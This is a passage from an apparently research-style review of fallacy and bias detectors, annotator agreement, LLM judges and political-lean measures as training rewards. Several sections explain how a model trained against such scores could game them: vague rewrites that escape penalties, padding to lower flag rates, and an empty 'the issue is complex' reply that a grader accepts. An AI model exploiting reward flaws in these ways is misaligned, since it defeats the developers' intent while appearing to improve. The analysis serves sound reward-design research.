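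The other figures from the Italian posts raise the same doubt about construct validity. Agreement was highest, at 0.71, for "doubt" (questioning someone's credibility) and "slogan" (a brief, striking phrase), neither of which has to involve an error in reasoning. It was lowest, at 0.34, for cherry picking, which a reader can confirm only by knowing what evidence the writer left out. Labels that concern wording did not always get high agreement, since "loaded language" reached only 0.44. Even so, a developer who kept only the labels with the best agreement would keep several that indicate little about the quality of an argument.

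Agreement can depend as much on who the annotators are as on which label they apply. In *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred*, Chen, Greschner and colleagues (2025) gave 1,000 short fallacious arguments to crowd workers in batches, with three people to a batch. Agreement on the type of fallacy, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.01 to 0.59. In *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), which covers arguments that leave a premise or conclusion unstated, agreement measured by alpha ranged from 0.22 to 0.75 between batches under the same guidelines, mainly because the annotators differed rather than the texts. An average agreement score can therefore hide pairs of annotators who barely agree.

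### Emotional appeals and biased wording

Detectors often receive an emotional appeal without the facts behind it. In *Justification of Emotional Appeal in Computational Argumentation*, Chen and Eger (2026) supplied those facts as passages of context and asked people whether the appeal was justified. The 1,176 pairs of emotional arguments and context came from British parliamentary debates and from arguments based on Wikipedia. Language models had written or altered part of the material. Five crowd workers rated each pair, and Chen and Eger kept the ratings of the three who agreed best with the rest of their group.

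Agreement was low even after this selection. Kappa was 0.275 when annotators labeled which emotion an argument appealed to. Correlations between their ratings, including ratings of how justified the appeal was, ranged from 0.29 to 0.39, where 1 would mean that they ranked the arguments identically.

On average, the annotators judged the appeals fairly well justified, and they rated stronger appeals no lower. In 893 comparisons of two arguments with the same context, the more emotional argument got the lower justification rating only 21% of the time. A perfectly reliable detector of emotional appeals would therefore have flagged mostly appeals that these readers accepted. The proportion of accepted appeals would probably be lower in ordinary writing, because most of the contexts in this dataset supported the argument.

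Biased wording is no easier for annotators to identify. Recasens, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Jurafsky (2013), in *Linguistic Models for Analyzing and Detecting Biased Language*, collected Wikipedia sentences in which an editor had changed a single word to remove bias. They showed 230 of these sentences to crowd workers, ten per sentence, and asked which word made the sentence biased. Individual workers chose the word the editor had changed 30% of the time, and the most popular answer for each sentence matched it 37% of the time.

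Two workers chose the same word 41% of the time, compared with 5% expected by chance. This gives a kappa of about 0.38, so the workers did share some sense of where bias lay. The editor's choice is also open to dispute. In a sentence saying that some Christians "eschew orthodox theology", the editor replaced "orthodox" while the workers objected to "eschew", and a reader could reasonably object to either word.

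Training annotators improves agreement. For *Neural Media Bias Detection Using Distant Supervision With BABE* (2022), Spinde, Plank and colleagues hired master's students with at least six months' experience of media bias research and discussed their labels with them weekly for the first three weeks. Eight of these annotators labelled 1,700 sentences from American news outlets as biased or not, with an alpha of 0.39. Crowd workers labelling the same sentences had reached 0.21, and agreement in some earlier collections was around zero. When five of the trained annotators labelled 3,700 sentences, alpha was 0.40.

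The crowd also found more bias than the trained annotators did, labelling 60% of the 1,700 sentences as biased by majority vote, compared with 44%. A detector trained on the crowd's labels would presumably flag more of the same news, and a model trained against that detector would receive more penalties. Neither percentage is obviously correct. Spinde and colleagues trained their annotators to distinguish bias from merely polarizing language and to set their politics aside, but acknowledge they can't guarantee neutrality.

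### Errors and legitimate differences

Some researchers attribute low agreement mostly to error, which better instructions and more careful annotators would remove. Others think careful people can reach different and equally defensible judgements, so forcing them to agree would discard information.

The benefit of training annotators and the jump in gamma when they reconcile their differences both support the error view. Annotators also make accidental mistakes. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) excludes texts with only three annotations because a lone dissenter may have clicked the wrong button. Two people making random mistakes on the same text might be 100 times less likely, so by that reasoning a 3–2 split is rarely an accident.

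Argument quality researchers increasingly accept that one argument can have several valid assessments. Romberg, Maurer and colleagues (2025) argue for this view in *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment*, on the grounds that people differ in experience, values and personality. They reviewed 103 datasets and found that only 24 preserved each annotator's judgements. For three datasets, researchers had excluded annotators who were inconsistent with the others. This is sensible if those annotators were careless, but it also removes anyone with a minority view and makes agreement look higher than it was.

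*ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset on the reasoning behind toxic comments, gives more direct evidence because its annotators reviewed why they had disagreed. They sorted their disagreements into errors, differences of interpretation, and compatible answers, where both labels were correct. Before this review, they gave identical answers for 34% to 82% of comments, depending on the question. After they corrected errors and counted compatible answers as agreement, they agreed on at least 72% of comments for every question. Most of the remaining disagreements were subjective, usually because the annotators had understood a comment differently. The annotators may have judged their own past answers generously, so the subjective share could be somewhat too high.

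Badly designed labels are another possible cause of disagreement. To detect them, Rair, Goupil and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black-Box Labels*, break each category into yes-or-no criteria and examine only the texts where at least one annotator said yes. Otherwise, a rare criterion would look reliable just because annotators agree that it is usually absent. If the remaining votes on a criterion often split evenly, its wording may be unclear. If two criteria keep applying to the same texts, the categories may overlap. In sales documents, they found that a few criteria caused most of the instability, and nearly half of the sentences that fitted any category fitted several. The method shows where a problem is, but not whether an even split comes from a vague criterion or a real difference of opinion.

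Annotators sometimes disagree about a fallacy because they know different facts, which fits neither view. Helwe and colleagues give the example "Use disinfectants or you will get Covid-19!" An annotator who believes that the virus spreads on surfaces sees a reasonable warning, while one who knows that it doesn't sees an appeal to fear. They need to check how the virus spreads, because clearer guidelines wouldn't settle the disagreement and it isn't about values.

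The evidence suggests that training and discussion can remove much of the disagreement, but that a substantial amount remains even between two experts who have spent months on the task.

### From a split vote to a fixed penalty

Most projects reduce several judgements to one label by majority vote. This works well when disagreement comes from random error. If each annotator is right 80% of the time and they make mistakes independently, a majority of three is right about 90% of the time and a majority of five about 94%.

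When careful readers are divided over a sentence, its majority-vote label depends partly on who is on the panel. If 60% of them would flag the sentence, a random panel of five would flag it by majority about 68% of the time and clear it the rest of the time. A detector trained on that label receives only a yes or no, not the split among readers.

The labelling procedure can also hide disagreement. With eight annotators, Spinde and colleagues marked 9% of sentences "no agreement". The larger set had five annotators, who can't tie on a yes-or-no question, so no sentence got that label even though alpha had barely changed. When three annotators chose three different fallacies, Chen and colleagues used the label from the annotator who agreed most with the others on average, so one person's opinion was treated as correct.

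A majority label becomes a fixed penalty when it is used in a reward. Suppose three of five annotators consider "poisoning children" loaded language in the river example, and two consider it an accurate description. On a list of ten equally weighted faults, the majority label lowers the sentence's score by 0.1, the same as if all five had objected. The policy receives this penalty each time the detector flags similar wording, so training makes it less likely to use a phrase that two of the five annotators found accurate.

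Reducing the penalty in proportion to the vote may not help much. With three votes out of five, the sentence would lose 0.06 instead of 0.1, but GRPO scales rewards by their spread within the group. If one of four answers contains the phrase and the other three score 1.0, that answer's advantage is about −1.7 with either penalty. The smaller penalty matters only when the answers also differ in other ways.

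A safer policy is to leave contested passages unpenalized, much as Helwe and colleagues make some flags optional in their benchmark. A developer would then need to predict which new passages people would dispute. In *Will Annotators Disagree?*, Homayounirad, Liscio and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict disagreement in a related task, identifying the human values behind an argument. With labels from four annotators, their best model reached an F1 of 0.80, compared with 0.51 for random guessing. If such predictions work for fallacies too, the developer would penalize fewer real faults but would also stop treating a narrow vote as proof of a fault.

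## What automated detectors respond to

Most tests of fallacy detectors measure whether the software can name the error in a text known to contain one. A developer who trains a model on the detector's labels also needs to know how often it flags sound arguments. Fewer researchers have measured this, and most of them found many false alarms.

### Quiz questions and matched arguments

The best-known test collection is LOGIC, which Jin, Lalwani and colleagues introduced in *Logical Fallacy Detection* (2022). It has 2,449 short examples of 13 types of fallacy, mostly from quiz websites, and the language models of the time did poorly on it. Yeh and colleagues point out in a comparison of datasets that LOGIC has no sound arguments. A program that called every text fallacious would therefore always be right about whether a LOGIC example contained a fallacy.

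Researchers who want sound examples have to find them outside LOGIC. *Autoformalizing Natural Language to First-Order Logic* (2024) mixes LOGIC with sentences from SNLI, a dataset built for a different task. A detector could do well on this mixture by learning to tell LOGIC's quiz questions from SNLI sentences, without assessing any reasoning.

Ruiz-Dolz and Lawrence (2023), in *Detecting Argumentative Fallacies in the Wild*, designed a better test. They trained RoBERTa, a fairly small language model, on snippets from Reddit and US presidential debates. On unseen snippets from the same sources, it separated fallacious from sound arguments with an F1 of 0.80. They then compiled 14 new arguments, one sound and one fallacious for each of seven argument schemes. RoBERTa flagged six of the seven fallacious arguments, but also five of the seven sound ones.

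GPT-4, which had no special training, showed the opposite pattern. Its F1 on the snippets was 0.51, barely above the 0.46 of random guessing. On the matched arguments, it flagged all seven fallacious ones and only two of the sound ones. It could tell a virologist's statement about viruses from Stephen Hawking's statement about AI, which suggests it used outside knowledge of who the experts were.

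However, this result depended on the question. When the prompt asked GPT-4 to choose between four named fallacies and "none", instead of asking only whether there was a fallacy, it flagged five of the seven sound arguments. One of these arguments cited the agreement of most climate scientists that humans are causing global warming, and GPT-4 labelled it an appeal to authority. Fourteen arguments are too few for a reliable error rate, but they show that listing fallacies in the prompt can cause false alarms.

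GPT-4's results also varied between tests. *Evaluation of an LLM in Identifying Logical Fallacies* (2024) reports an accuracy of 0.79 on another labelled dataset. This adds to the doubt about the fallacy rates that Mouchel and colleagues measured using GPT-4 as the judge.

### Naming fallacies in new material

More recent models still misname many fallacies, though better prompts help. In *Beyond Logical Forms*, Papadopulos, Alam and Da San Martino (2026) tested six models on LOGIC. When the prompt gave only the 13 fallacy names, the models chose the right one for 56% to 63% of the texts. Papadopulos and colleagues then had a model extract typical patterns from LOGIC's training examples, such as treating a claim as true because nobody has disproved it. When the prompt included these patterns, similar examples and explanations, OpenAI's o4-mini reached 74%. *Follow My Lead* (2025) also reports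 substantial gains for models including Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash from breaking each fallacy into a series of yes-or-no steps.

Accuracy differed greatly between fallacies. Circular reasoning was the easiest to detect for every model that Papadopulos and colleagues tested, while GPT-4.1-mini missed every case of equivocation. Both fallacies are visible in the wording, so a developer who scores only fallacies of that kind still has to test the detector on each of them. Emotional language was also one of the harder categories. *ArgBench* (2026) gives examples in which Llama 3.3 and a Mistral model labelled appeals to emotion as a false dilemma and a fallacy of relevance.

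Patterns from one dataset helped little on others. Papadopulos and colleagues gave o4-mini the LOGIC patterns and tested it on Reddit comments and US election debates. Accuracy rose from 82.8% to 84.7% on the comments and fell from 67.3% to 65.5% on the debates. The test sets had only 105 and 187 texts, so each change amounts to two or three texts. Accuracy on the debates rose to 81.7% when the prompt included similar examples from the debates themselves.

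Emotional language made up 62.5% of the debate test set, so a program that always answered "emotional language" would have come within five points of o4-mini's 67.3%. Papadopulos and colleagues suggest that the high score with local examples may also depend on this category, because similar wording is especially helpful for recognizing it.

Detectors trained for the task can do very well on text that resembles their training data. Yeh and colleagues trained small models on their dataset of news comments, and the best reached an F1 of 0.86 at detecting fallacies in the test set, ahead of the leading language models of 2024. But the same crowd workers wrote the training and test comments, following the same instructions. A language model being trained on a detector's scores will write differently from those workers, and the difference will grow as training continues.

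### Flags on sound arguments

Xu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Socrates or Smartypants*, measured false alarms. They collected 502 fallacious posts from a Reddit forum for deliberately bad science questions, such as "Why do meteors always land in craters?", and 502 sound sentences from ordinary web text. The two groups differ so much in style that telling them apart should be easy. All nine models tested, from 2024 and early 2025, caught almost all of the fallacies but also flagged many of the sound sentences.

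Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, tended to raise more false alarms than other models. For example, Claude 3.7 flagged the advice that beginners should start with a flat board because it considered the rule too general. Xu and colleagues suspect that a prompt about fallacies leads models to expect one. Boudry predicted much the same of students whose professor tells them to look for fallacies. The reasoning models were generally better at naming fallacies, so a developer who chose a judge by its naming accuracy could end up with more false alarms.

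The judges also differed in how many labels they gave. On the same 502 posts, the Claude 3.7 models gave about 700 more labels than OpenAI's o3-mini, or roughly 1.4 more per post. If a reward counted labels, changing the judge would change the penalty for the same text.

Newer models are still strict, but to different degrees. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) had three newer models rate the logical accuracy of comments from Yeh and colleagues' dataset on a scale of 1 to 5. The table gives the average ratings.

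| Judge | Sound comments | Fallacious comments | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.59 | 2.35 | 1.24 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.38 | 2.68 | 0.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.85 | 2.19 | 0.66 |

All three judges rated sound comments higher on average, so their scores carry some information about reasoning. But if a developer set the pass mark at 3, the average sound comment would pass with Gemini or GPT-5.2 and fail with Claude. Some of Claude's strictness may be justified, because the dataset's "no fallacy" labels are doubtful. When two experts checked those labels for Yeh and colleagues, kappa was only 0.40 for one and 0.23 for the other.

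The models were less influenced than people by one irrelevant factor, who had supposedly written a comment. Nahar and colleagues told 505 participants that the comments were written by a human, an AI or some mixture of the two, or told them nothing about the source. Participants rated fallacious comments at about 3.4 if they believed a human had written them and about 2.5 if they believed an AI had. The same information made little difference to the models' ratings. This is an advantage for automated judges, though the researchers had chosen fairly uncontroversial topics.

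### Why most flags can be wrong

Even a fairly accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms if fallacies are rare. Suppose 10% of passages contain a fallacy, and a detector catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 15% of the rest. In 1,000 passages, it flags 80 of the 100 fallacious ones and 135 of the other 900. Only 80 of its 215 flags, about 37%, are correct.

The share of flags that are correct falls as training reduces fallacies. If only 20 of 1,000 passages contain fallacies, the detector flags 16 of those and 147 of the 980 sound passages, so only about 10% of its flags are correct. From then on, the policy can lower its flag rate much further only by changing sound passages.

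Reducing false alarms makes a detector's flags more reliable than catching more fallacies does. Suppose 10% of passages contain a fallacy. If a detector caught every one but also flagged 15% of sound passages, only 43% of its flags would be correct. That share would rise to 82% if the detector caught 80% of the fallacies and wrongly flagged 2% of sound passages.

The original detector is still more than five times as likely to flag a fallacious passage as a sound one, so the reward favors sound reasoning on average. Random false alarms would tend to cancel out over many answers, but in the tests above they often fell on particular kinds of argument, such as appeals to scientific consensus, personal criticism and general advice. A model could therefore avoid many flags by no longer making such arguments, without correcting any errors.

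### Detecting and correcting bias on Wikipedia

Wikipedia requires its articles to have a "neutral point of view". *Seeing Like an AI* (Ashkinaze, Guan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Mistral Medium could apply this rule to 300 passages. Editors had flagged half of the passages for biased language, and the other half were editors' neutral rewrites. Accuracy averaged 58% across models and prompts, compared with 50% for guessing. The best combination of model and prompt reached about 64%. Including Wikipedia's policy in the prompt made no significant difference.

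The models recognized 63% of the biased passages but also flagged 47% of the neutral ones. If 10% of passages were biased, only about 13% of the flagged passages would be biased, compared with 10% of passages picked at random. These are old models, and GPT-4, the largest, did best, so current ones may be more accurate. Recasens and colleagues found that crowd workers also had difficulty with the task.

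The models' mistakes show that they responded to obviously subjective words, such as "brilliant". They did well on biased passages with such a word and poorly on those without one, and they flagged some neutral passages that contained one. One passage reported that an advertisement had called Barack Obama a hypocrite. GPT-4 flagged this as an opinion presented as fact, although the passage attributed the word to the advertisement. A policy trained on this judgement would learn to leave out what the advertisement said.

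The direction of the errors depended on the model. Without examples in the prompt, GPT-3.5 labeled 83% of passages biased, while Mistral Medium usually erred by labeling biased passages neutral. GPT-4 made both kinds of error about equally often.

Ashkinaze and colleagues then had GPT-4 rewrite 200 biased passages and compared its changes with the editors'. GPT-4 removed 79% of the words that editors had removed, but only 37% of its removals matched theirs. Leaving aside common function words, it cut an average of 5.8 words and added 8.0, while editors cut 2.4 and added 1.4. In one passage, the editor deleted only "unfortunately", while GPT-4 made many other changes as well. When told to change only what was necessary, GPT-4 made fewer extra edits but missed more of the words that editors had cut.

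Some of the extra changes were improvements. One passage said that a herbal clinic "can treat" certain conditions. The editor changed this to "treats", which is more confident, while GPT-4 wrote "claims to treat" in one version. Another version said only that the clinic "provides services", which avoids endorsing the treatment but omits what the clinic says it can do.

When 147 crowd workers compared rewrites without knowing who had written them, they judged GPT-4's version more neutral about 70% of the time. They said both kinds of rewrite removed information in roughly 40% of cases. They also tended to find GPT-4's versions more fluent, which may partly explain their preference. A developer who measured neutrality by such readers' preferences would probably reward broad rewriting, which a measure based on editors' decisions would penalize.

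### One model, different political scores

The same model can get different political bias scores on different tests. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) gave 66 models the questionnaire that Swiss voters use to find candidates who share their views. The models' answers clustered to the left of the average position in the Swiss parliament. Barmettler then asked nine leading models to vote on 48 national referendums, but excluded Gemini from the analysis because it almost always refused.

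The eight models agreed with the left-wing Social Democrats 4 percentage points more than with the centrist party on the questionnaire, but 22 points less on the referendums. A model's position on the questionnaire did not predict how it voted, though eight models are too few to rule out a connection.

Part of the difference may come from the tests' design, since the questionnaire allowed four degrees of agreement and the referendums allowed only yes or no. GPT-5.4 matched the public's decision in 97.9% of the referendums, so it may have remembered some results from its training data instead of weighing the proposals. Still, a developer who used the questionnaire to move these models toward the center would push them to the right, while one who used the referendums might leave them alone.

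A score that measures only left-right bias can also miss other kinds. Grok voted no on 45 of the 48 referendums, rejecting 91% of proposals where a yes vote was progressive and 94% of those where a yes vote was conservative. Grok would look nearly neutral on such a score, although it opposed almost every change.

Judges that score other texts also vary. In *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, 2026), four LLM judges rated articles about 1,394 politicians from Wikipedia and from Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by xAI's Grok. All four received the same definition of neutrality, but DeepSeek rated 86.9% of the articles neutral and Claude only 25%.

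The judges agreed much more on which encyclopedia was more neutral. All four, including Grok, rated Grokipedia as more biased on average, though the gap was nearly six times as large in Claude's ratings as in Grok's. Vlahos and colleagues checked whether their definition, which drew on Wikipedia's policy, had favored Wikipedia. When they removed it from the prompt for a sample of articles, 86% of the ratings stayed the same.

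Agreement on comparisons is encouraging for training, because under GRPO a judge that was equally strict with every answer would cause no harm. But strictness matters if the developer reduces the ratings to "neutral" or "biased". If each of four answers to a prompt had an independent 86.9% chance of being rated neutral, as with DeepSeek here, all four would get the same reward in about 57% of groups. The policy would learn nothing about neutrality from those groups.

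### Political lean in reward models

Reward models can favor one political side even when they weren't trained to score politics. For *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 write 13,855 pairs of political statements. Each pair had one left-leaning and one right-leaning statement on the same topic and in a similar style. Three public reward models, which other developers had trained on people's preferences between answers, all gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average.

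Fulay and colleagues tested whether the left-leaning statements scored higher because the people who supplied the preferences leaned left. They trained new reward models without those preferences, to score true statements above false ones. They used three sizes of language model and four datasets, which covered everyday facts, science, facts from Wikipedia and common misconceptions. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the left-leaning statements still scored higher on average, and larger models usually leaned further left.

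Fulay and colleagues found political content in only about 2% of one truthfulness dataset and less than 1% of the others, and the lean appeared even though they had removed that content before training, so it probably did not cause the lean. Style could also have contributed. If false statements and right-leaning ones both used "not" more often, for example, a reward model could learn to give lower scores to text containing the word. Fulay and colleagues tested this with a very simple model that saw only short runs of words. It showed a similar lean when trained on the everyday facts, which language models had generated, but not when trained on the other three datasets. Style may explain the result for the everyday facts, but probably not all the results.

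A third explanation is that left-leaning statements are more often true, at least on questions where science has a clear answer. The results by topic give this only limited support. If scientific accuracy were the main cause, the lean should be especially strong on climate change. But in the reward models trained on truthfulness, the lean was strongest on labor unions and close to the baseline topic's level on climate change. These models favored the right-leaning statements on the death penalty and taxes.

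The lean may also come from the models' original training text, where they could learn which positions tend to appear alongside factual writing. Fulay and colleagues raise a version of this idea but leave the cause open. Their statements may also contribute to the lean, because GPT-3.5 may have expressed one side's views more naturally than the other's.

More recent research doesn't settle the dispute. Barmettler considers training on human preferences the likely cause of the left lean in finished language models, citing evidence that it moves their opinions toward those of liberal, higher-income people. This could explain the lean in the three public reward models, but not in the ones trained only on truthfulness. Barmettler's referendum results also suggest that a lean on short, general statements, like those in Fulay and colleagues' pairs, may not carry over to concrete proposals. Even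 if a reward model's training data contains no politics, a developer can't assume the model will be politically neutral.

### Agreement between graders

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to grade six models on 1,350 pairs of political requests. The two requests in each pair came from opposing sides of an issue, and the grader judged whether the responses were equally helpful. Anthropic, which also trains Claude to be even-handed, compared the grades with those from other models. Sonnet 4.5 agreed with OpenAI's GPT-5 on 92% of pairs and with Claude Opus 4.1 on 94%. Human graders in a similar task had agreed only 85% of the time.

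These percentages don't account for agreement by chance. The six models' scores for even-handedness averaged about 90%. If two graders each called 90% of pairs even-handed at random, they would agree on 82%. Observed agreement of 92% would then give a kappa of about 0.56, which is moderate. The models may still be more consistent than people, which is useful in a training reward because an inconsistent grader adds noise. But they could also make the same mistakes as each other.

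Anthropic looked at the responses on which the graders disagreed. The appendix to *Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair even-handed when one response had not engaged with the request, for example by saying only that the issue was complex and that people had different views. GPT-5 also accepted some pairs in which both responses helped but one argued its case much better. Claude rated these pairs uneven.

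Such cases were rare enough that agreement still reached 92%, but they could become common if a developer used GPT-5's grades as a reward. It is easy to write that an issue is complex, and the remark fits almost any political question. If the grader gives that remark the same grade as a full answer, the model being trained can score well without learning to argue the side that is harder for it to argue.

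## How overlapping labels distort a total score

A developer has to combine a text's labels into one number, and that total can be misleading even when each label is reasonable. One phrase often fits several labels, so adding them up penalizes it several times, which is called overcounting. Each extra label also adds another chance of wrongly flagging a sound passage. Nobody appears to have measured these effects in training on a summed fallacy score, but their possible size can be calculated, and several research groups have studied the same problem in rubrics.

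### Three ways to count the same flags

In the river example, the sentence "The plant's owners knew the water was poisoning children, and they kept pumping" drew three flags, for emotional appeal, loaded wording and an attack on character. Suppose a model replaces it with "Concerns have been raised about water quality near the facility. It is a complex situation." A strict detector might flag the first sentence for vague sourcing, since it doesn't say who raised the concerns, and the second for evading the issue. If the total counts every flag, the replacement scores better, with two flags to the original's three. If it counts each flagged sentence once, the original scores better, because it has only one flagged sentence and the replacement has two.

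| Rule | Penalties for the blunt sentence | Penalties for the vague rewrite | Text with the higher reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| One penalty per label | 3 | 2 | Vague rewrite |
| One penalty per flagged span | 1 | 2 | Blunt sentence |
| One penalty per flagged passage | 1 | 1 | Neither |

The ranking also depends on where spans begin and end and on which labels the detector has. If the detector marked phrases instead of sentences, "owners knew" and "poisoning children" would be separate spans, and the two texts would tie at two penalties each. A detector with no labels for vagueness would give the rewrite no penalties, so the rewrite would score better under every rule.

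Penalizing each passage at most once avoids overcounting, but any faults after the first go unpenalized. If every answer to a prompt contains at least one flag, they all get the same reward, which gives GRPO no training signal.

### Scoring a span that fits several labels

Helwe and colleagues faced a similar problem when they graded detectors, because many spans in their benchmark have more than one acceptable label. They compare each span that a detector marks with each span in the answer key:

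match = (length of the overlap ÷ length of the span being scored) × (1 if the label is acceptable, otherwise 0).

The score for how many of the listed fallacies the detector found is the average of the best match for each span in the key, excluding optional spans, for which "no fallacy" is also an acceptable answer. The score for how many of the detector's flags were right uses the best match for each span the detector marked.

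Counting only the best match prevents a detector from getting credit twice for the same fallacy. One of their examples is "You are a liar. Therefore you are wrong", which contains a single fallacy of credibility. Suppose a detector marks the first quarter of the passage as one such fallacy and the whole passage as another. An older metric added the two match scores, 0.25 and 1, which credited the detector with finding 125% of the fallacies. Counting only the best match gives 100%.

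This metric grades detectors, not the texts they analyze, but a developer could adapt it for a reward by penalizing each span once, however many labels fit it, and exempting the optional spans. The benchmark has 203 spans, 14 of them optional, which carry 254 fallacy labels in total. One penalty per label would give 254 penalties, about a third more than the 189 given by one penalty per non-optional span.

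The drawback is that separate faults in one span count as one. A sentence that misquotes an opponent and then draws an invalid conclusion from the misquotation receives a single penalty, so correcting only the misquotation does not improve the score.

### How false alarms accumulate

If each of *k* labels independently misfires on a share *p* of clean passages, the chance that a clean passage gets at least one flag is

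1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

With 20 labels that each misfire on 3% of clean passages, about 46% of clean passages get at least one flag. With 38 labels that each misfire on 2%, the share is about 54%. To keep that share at 5% with 38 labels, each label could misfire on only about one clean passage in 740.

Anthropic also says of its political bias test that the more dimensions a test checks, the fewer models will pass as even-handed. For example, even balanced pairs of responses would rarely pass a test that required words like "although" to appear in the same position in both.

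Developers have a reason to keep adding labels anyway. Mahmoud and colleagues found that 90.2% of the weight in the rubrics they studied rewarded things an answer should contain, and only 8.6% rewarded leaving things out. They suggest that listing all the ways an answer can mislead is much harder than listing what it should include. A fallacy score lists only things to avoid, so it will always look incomplete. But *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026), which describes how experts write rubrics for training, warns that splitting criteria as finely as possible makes the reward worse. Its rubrics use the smallest criteria that are still meaningful.

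According to *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026), a long list of criteria can give a steadier total than a single overall verdict if the judge's errors on different criteria are independent, because those errors average out. The paper adds that correlated errors don't average out.

### When labels fire together

Fallacy and bias labels are unlikely to be independent. A phrase such as "poisoning children" can trigger labels for loaded wording, emotional appeal, fear and pity at once, whether or not the phrase is accurate.

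Suppose the 20 labels fall into four groups of five, and the labels in a group always misfire together. A clean passage still gets 0.6 false flags on average, but only about 11% of clean passages get any, and those average about five each instead of 1.3. If all 20 labels misfired together, 3% of clean passages would get 20 false flags each.

Flagging 11% of clean passages could be worse for training than flagging 46%, because the passages that get five flags probably share a subject or type of argument. A sound paragraph about children's deaths, penalized five times, would score below a paragraph with four separate reasoning errors, each penalized once. A developer who checked only how many clean passages the detector flagged would miss this and think that 11% was a great improvement.

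Correlation also removes most of the benefit of a long list. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, consider *m* equally weighted criteria whose errors all have variance σ² and correlate with each other by ρ. The variance of the summed error is then

σ² × [*m* + *m*(*m* − 1)ρ].

A list of *m* labels with an average pairwise correlation of ρ is only as reliable as *m* ÷ [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ] independent criteria. If ρ is 0.3, 20 labels are as reliable as about 3.0 independent ones and 38 labels as about 3.1, so the 18 extra labels add almost nothing. Even these figures are optimistic, because the calculation assumes that every label favors the better text at least slightly, and a label that is applied equally often to sound and unsound arguments adds only noise.

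Rubrics that reward good features overcount too. Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Not All Criteria Matter* with two answers about longer hours. One explains the benefits and drawbacks, while the other is less informative but makes a recommendation. Three overlapping criteria all give credit for that recommendation, so the less informative answer wins.

### Counts, rates and length

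A total also depends on the text's length. If a detector wrongly flags 2% of sound sentences, an answer of ten sound sentences has an 18% chance of at least one flag, and an answer of 40 has a 55% chance. A raw count and a penalty per passage therefore both favor short answers, even when a longer one is just as careful and more informative.

Dividing the count by the number of sentences removes this disadvantage but rewards padding. Three flags in ten sentences give a rate of 0.30. Adding ten bland sentences lowers the rate to 0.15 with all three faults still there, while correcting one fault without adding anything lowers it only to 0.20. Padding therefore improves the score more than a real correction does. It is also much easier, and models readily learn to write more when length is rewarded.

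A developer could divide by the number of arguments instead, so that bland sentences wouldn't change the rate. This would require a second detector to count arguments, and a model could still lower the rate by adding trivial ones. Comparing only answers of similar length would avoid both problems, but the model could then no longer learn from the reward which questions need long answers.

### A list of 38 techniques

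In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) compiled 38 techniques for favoring one political side in a text. They used the list in training that made a small model more even-handed. The techniques fall into seven categories, including what information a text selects, how it assigns blame and whose views it cites.

The list covers faults that traditional lists of fallacies miss. A judge could give "Concerns have been raised about water quality" three labels, for using the passive voice to hide who acted, for unattributed sourcing and for euphemism. But the blunt sentence could get five. "Poisoning" could count as emotionally charged wording and as dysphemism (harsh language for an opponent's actions). "The plant's owners knew" could count as personalizing blame, as casting the owners as villains and as an attack on character. If the labels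 were added up, the vague sentence would again get the better total score.

Some labels on the list pull in opposite directions:

- **Selective sourcing and false balance.** Selective sourcing means relying mainly on sources from one side, and false balance means giving equal weight to unequal arguments. The definitions don't contradict each other, because selective sourcing applies only when the writer ignores equally qualified sources. But a judge that doesn't know how strong the evidence is can't tell which fault a text has, and a writer who corrects one may be charged with the other.
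- **Hedging and unqualified assertion.** "The policy arguably failed" could count as hedging. "The failed policy" could count as presupposition, which means treating a disputed claim as settled.
- **Anecdotes and systemic analysis.** One entry covers reporting an issue through individual stories instead of systemic analysis, "or vice versa". Almost any article does one or the other.

Different lists can also conflict. Phan and colleagues include "undercutting by conjunction", where a writer makes a point and then weakens it with "but", "however" or "although". Anthropic's evaluation treats "however" and "although" as signs that a response acknowledges the other side. Both readings are reasonable. "The policy cut costs; however, waiting times rose" acknowledges a drawback and also weakens the point before it. A developer who added both measures into one total would penalize and reward the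 same word.

Phan and colleagues have a good defense against most of these objections because they don't add up the labels. They describe the list as a guide for articulating bias, "not as a mandatory checklist", and tell the judge to focus on the most important biases. The judge reads two responses on matched topics, one associated with the left and one with the right, and gives the pair a single score from 0 to 2. Most of the techniques count as bias only when a model applies them to one side, so using "however" equally in both responses doesn't count.

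The number of labels can still affect the score, because the judge's instructions describe a score of 1 as using techniques "sparingly" and a score of 2 as using "multiple techniques". A judge that applies three labels to one harsh word might give the higher score. The evaluation also has a separate helpfulness judge that counts emotional appeals as a strength, while the bias list includes emotionally charged words.

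### Multiplying instead of adding

In training, Phan and colleagues multiply a balance score by a helpfulness score. On open-ended political questions, a balanced answer gets 4 points for balance, a moderately slanted one 2 and a strongly slanted one 1. The same judge gives 3 points for a helpful answer, 1 for one that avoids taking any position and 0 for a broken one.

A balanced answer that takes no position therefore scores 4 × 1 = 4, and a helpful but moderately slanted one scores 2 × 3 = 6. If the developer added the points instead, both answers would score 5. Multiplying prevents a model from making up for a useless answer with perfect balance, but it also magnifies the judge's mistakes. If the judge wrongly marks a balanced and helpful answer as taking no position, the reward falls from 12 to 4.

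### Correcting the weights

For lists that a developer does want to add up, Shen and colleagues propose a correction called whitening. It converts the criteria into uncorrelated scores with equal variance, and weights those equally. The resulting weights for the original criteria are

weights ∝ Σ^(−1/2) × **1**.

Here Σ is the covariance matrix, a table of how much each pair of criteria varies together, and **1** is a column of ones. A developer can estimate Σ from ordinary model answers, without asking anyone which answers are better.

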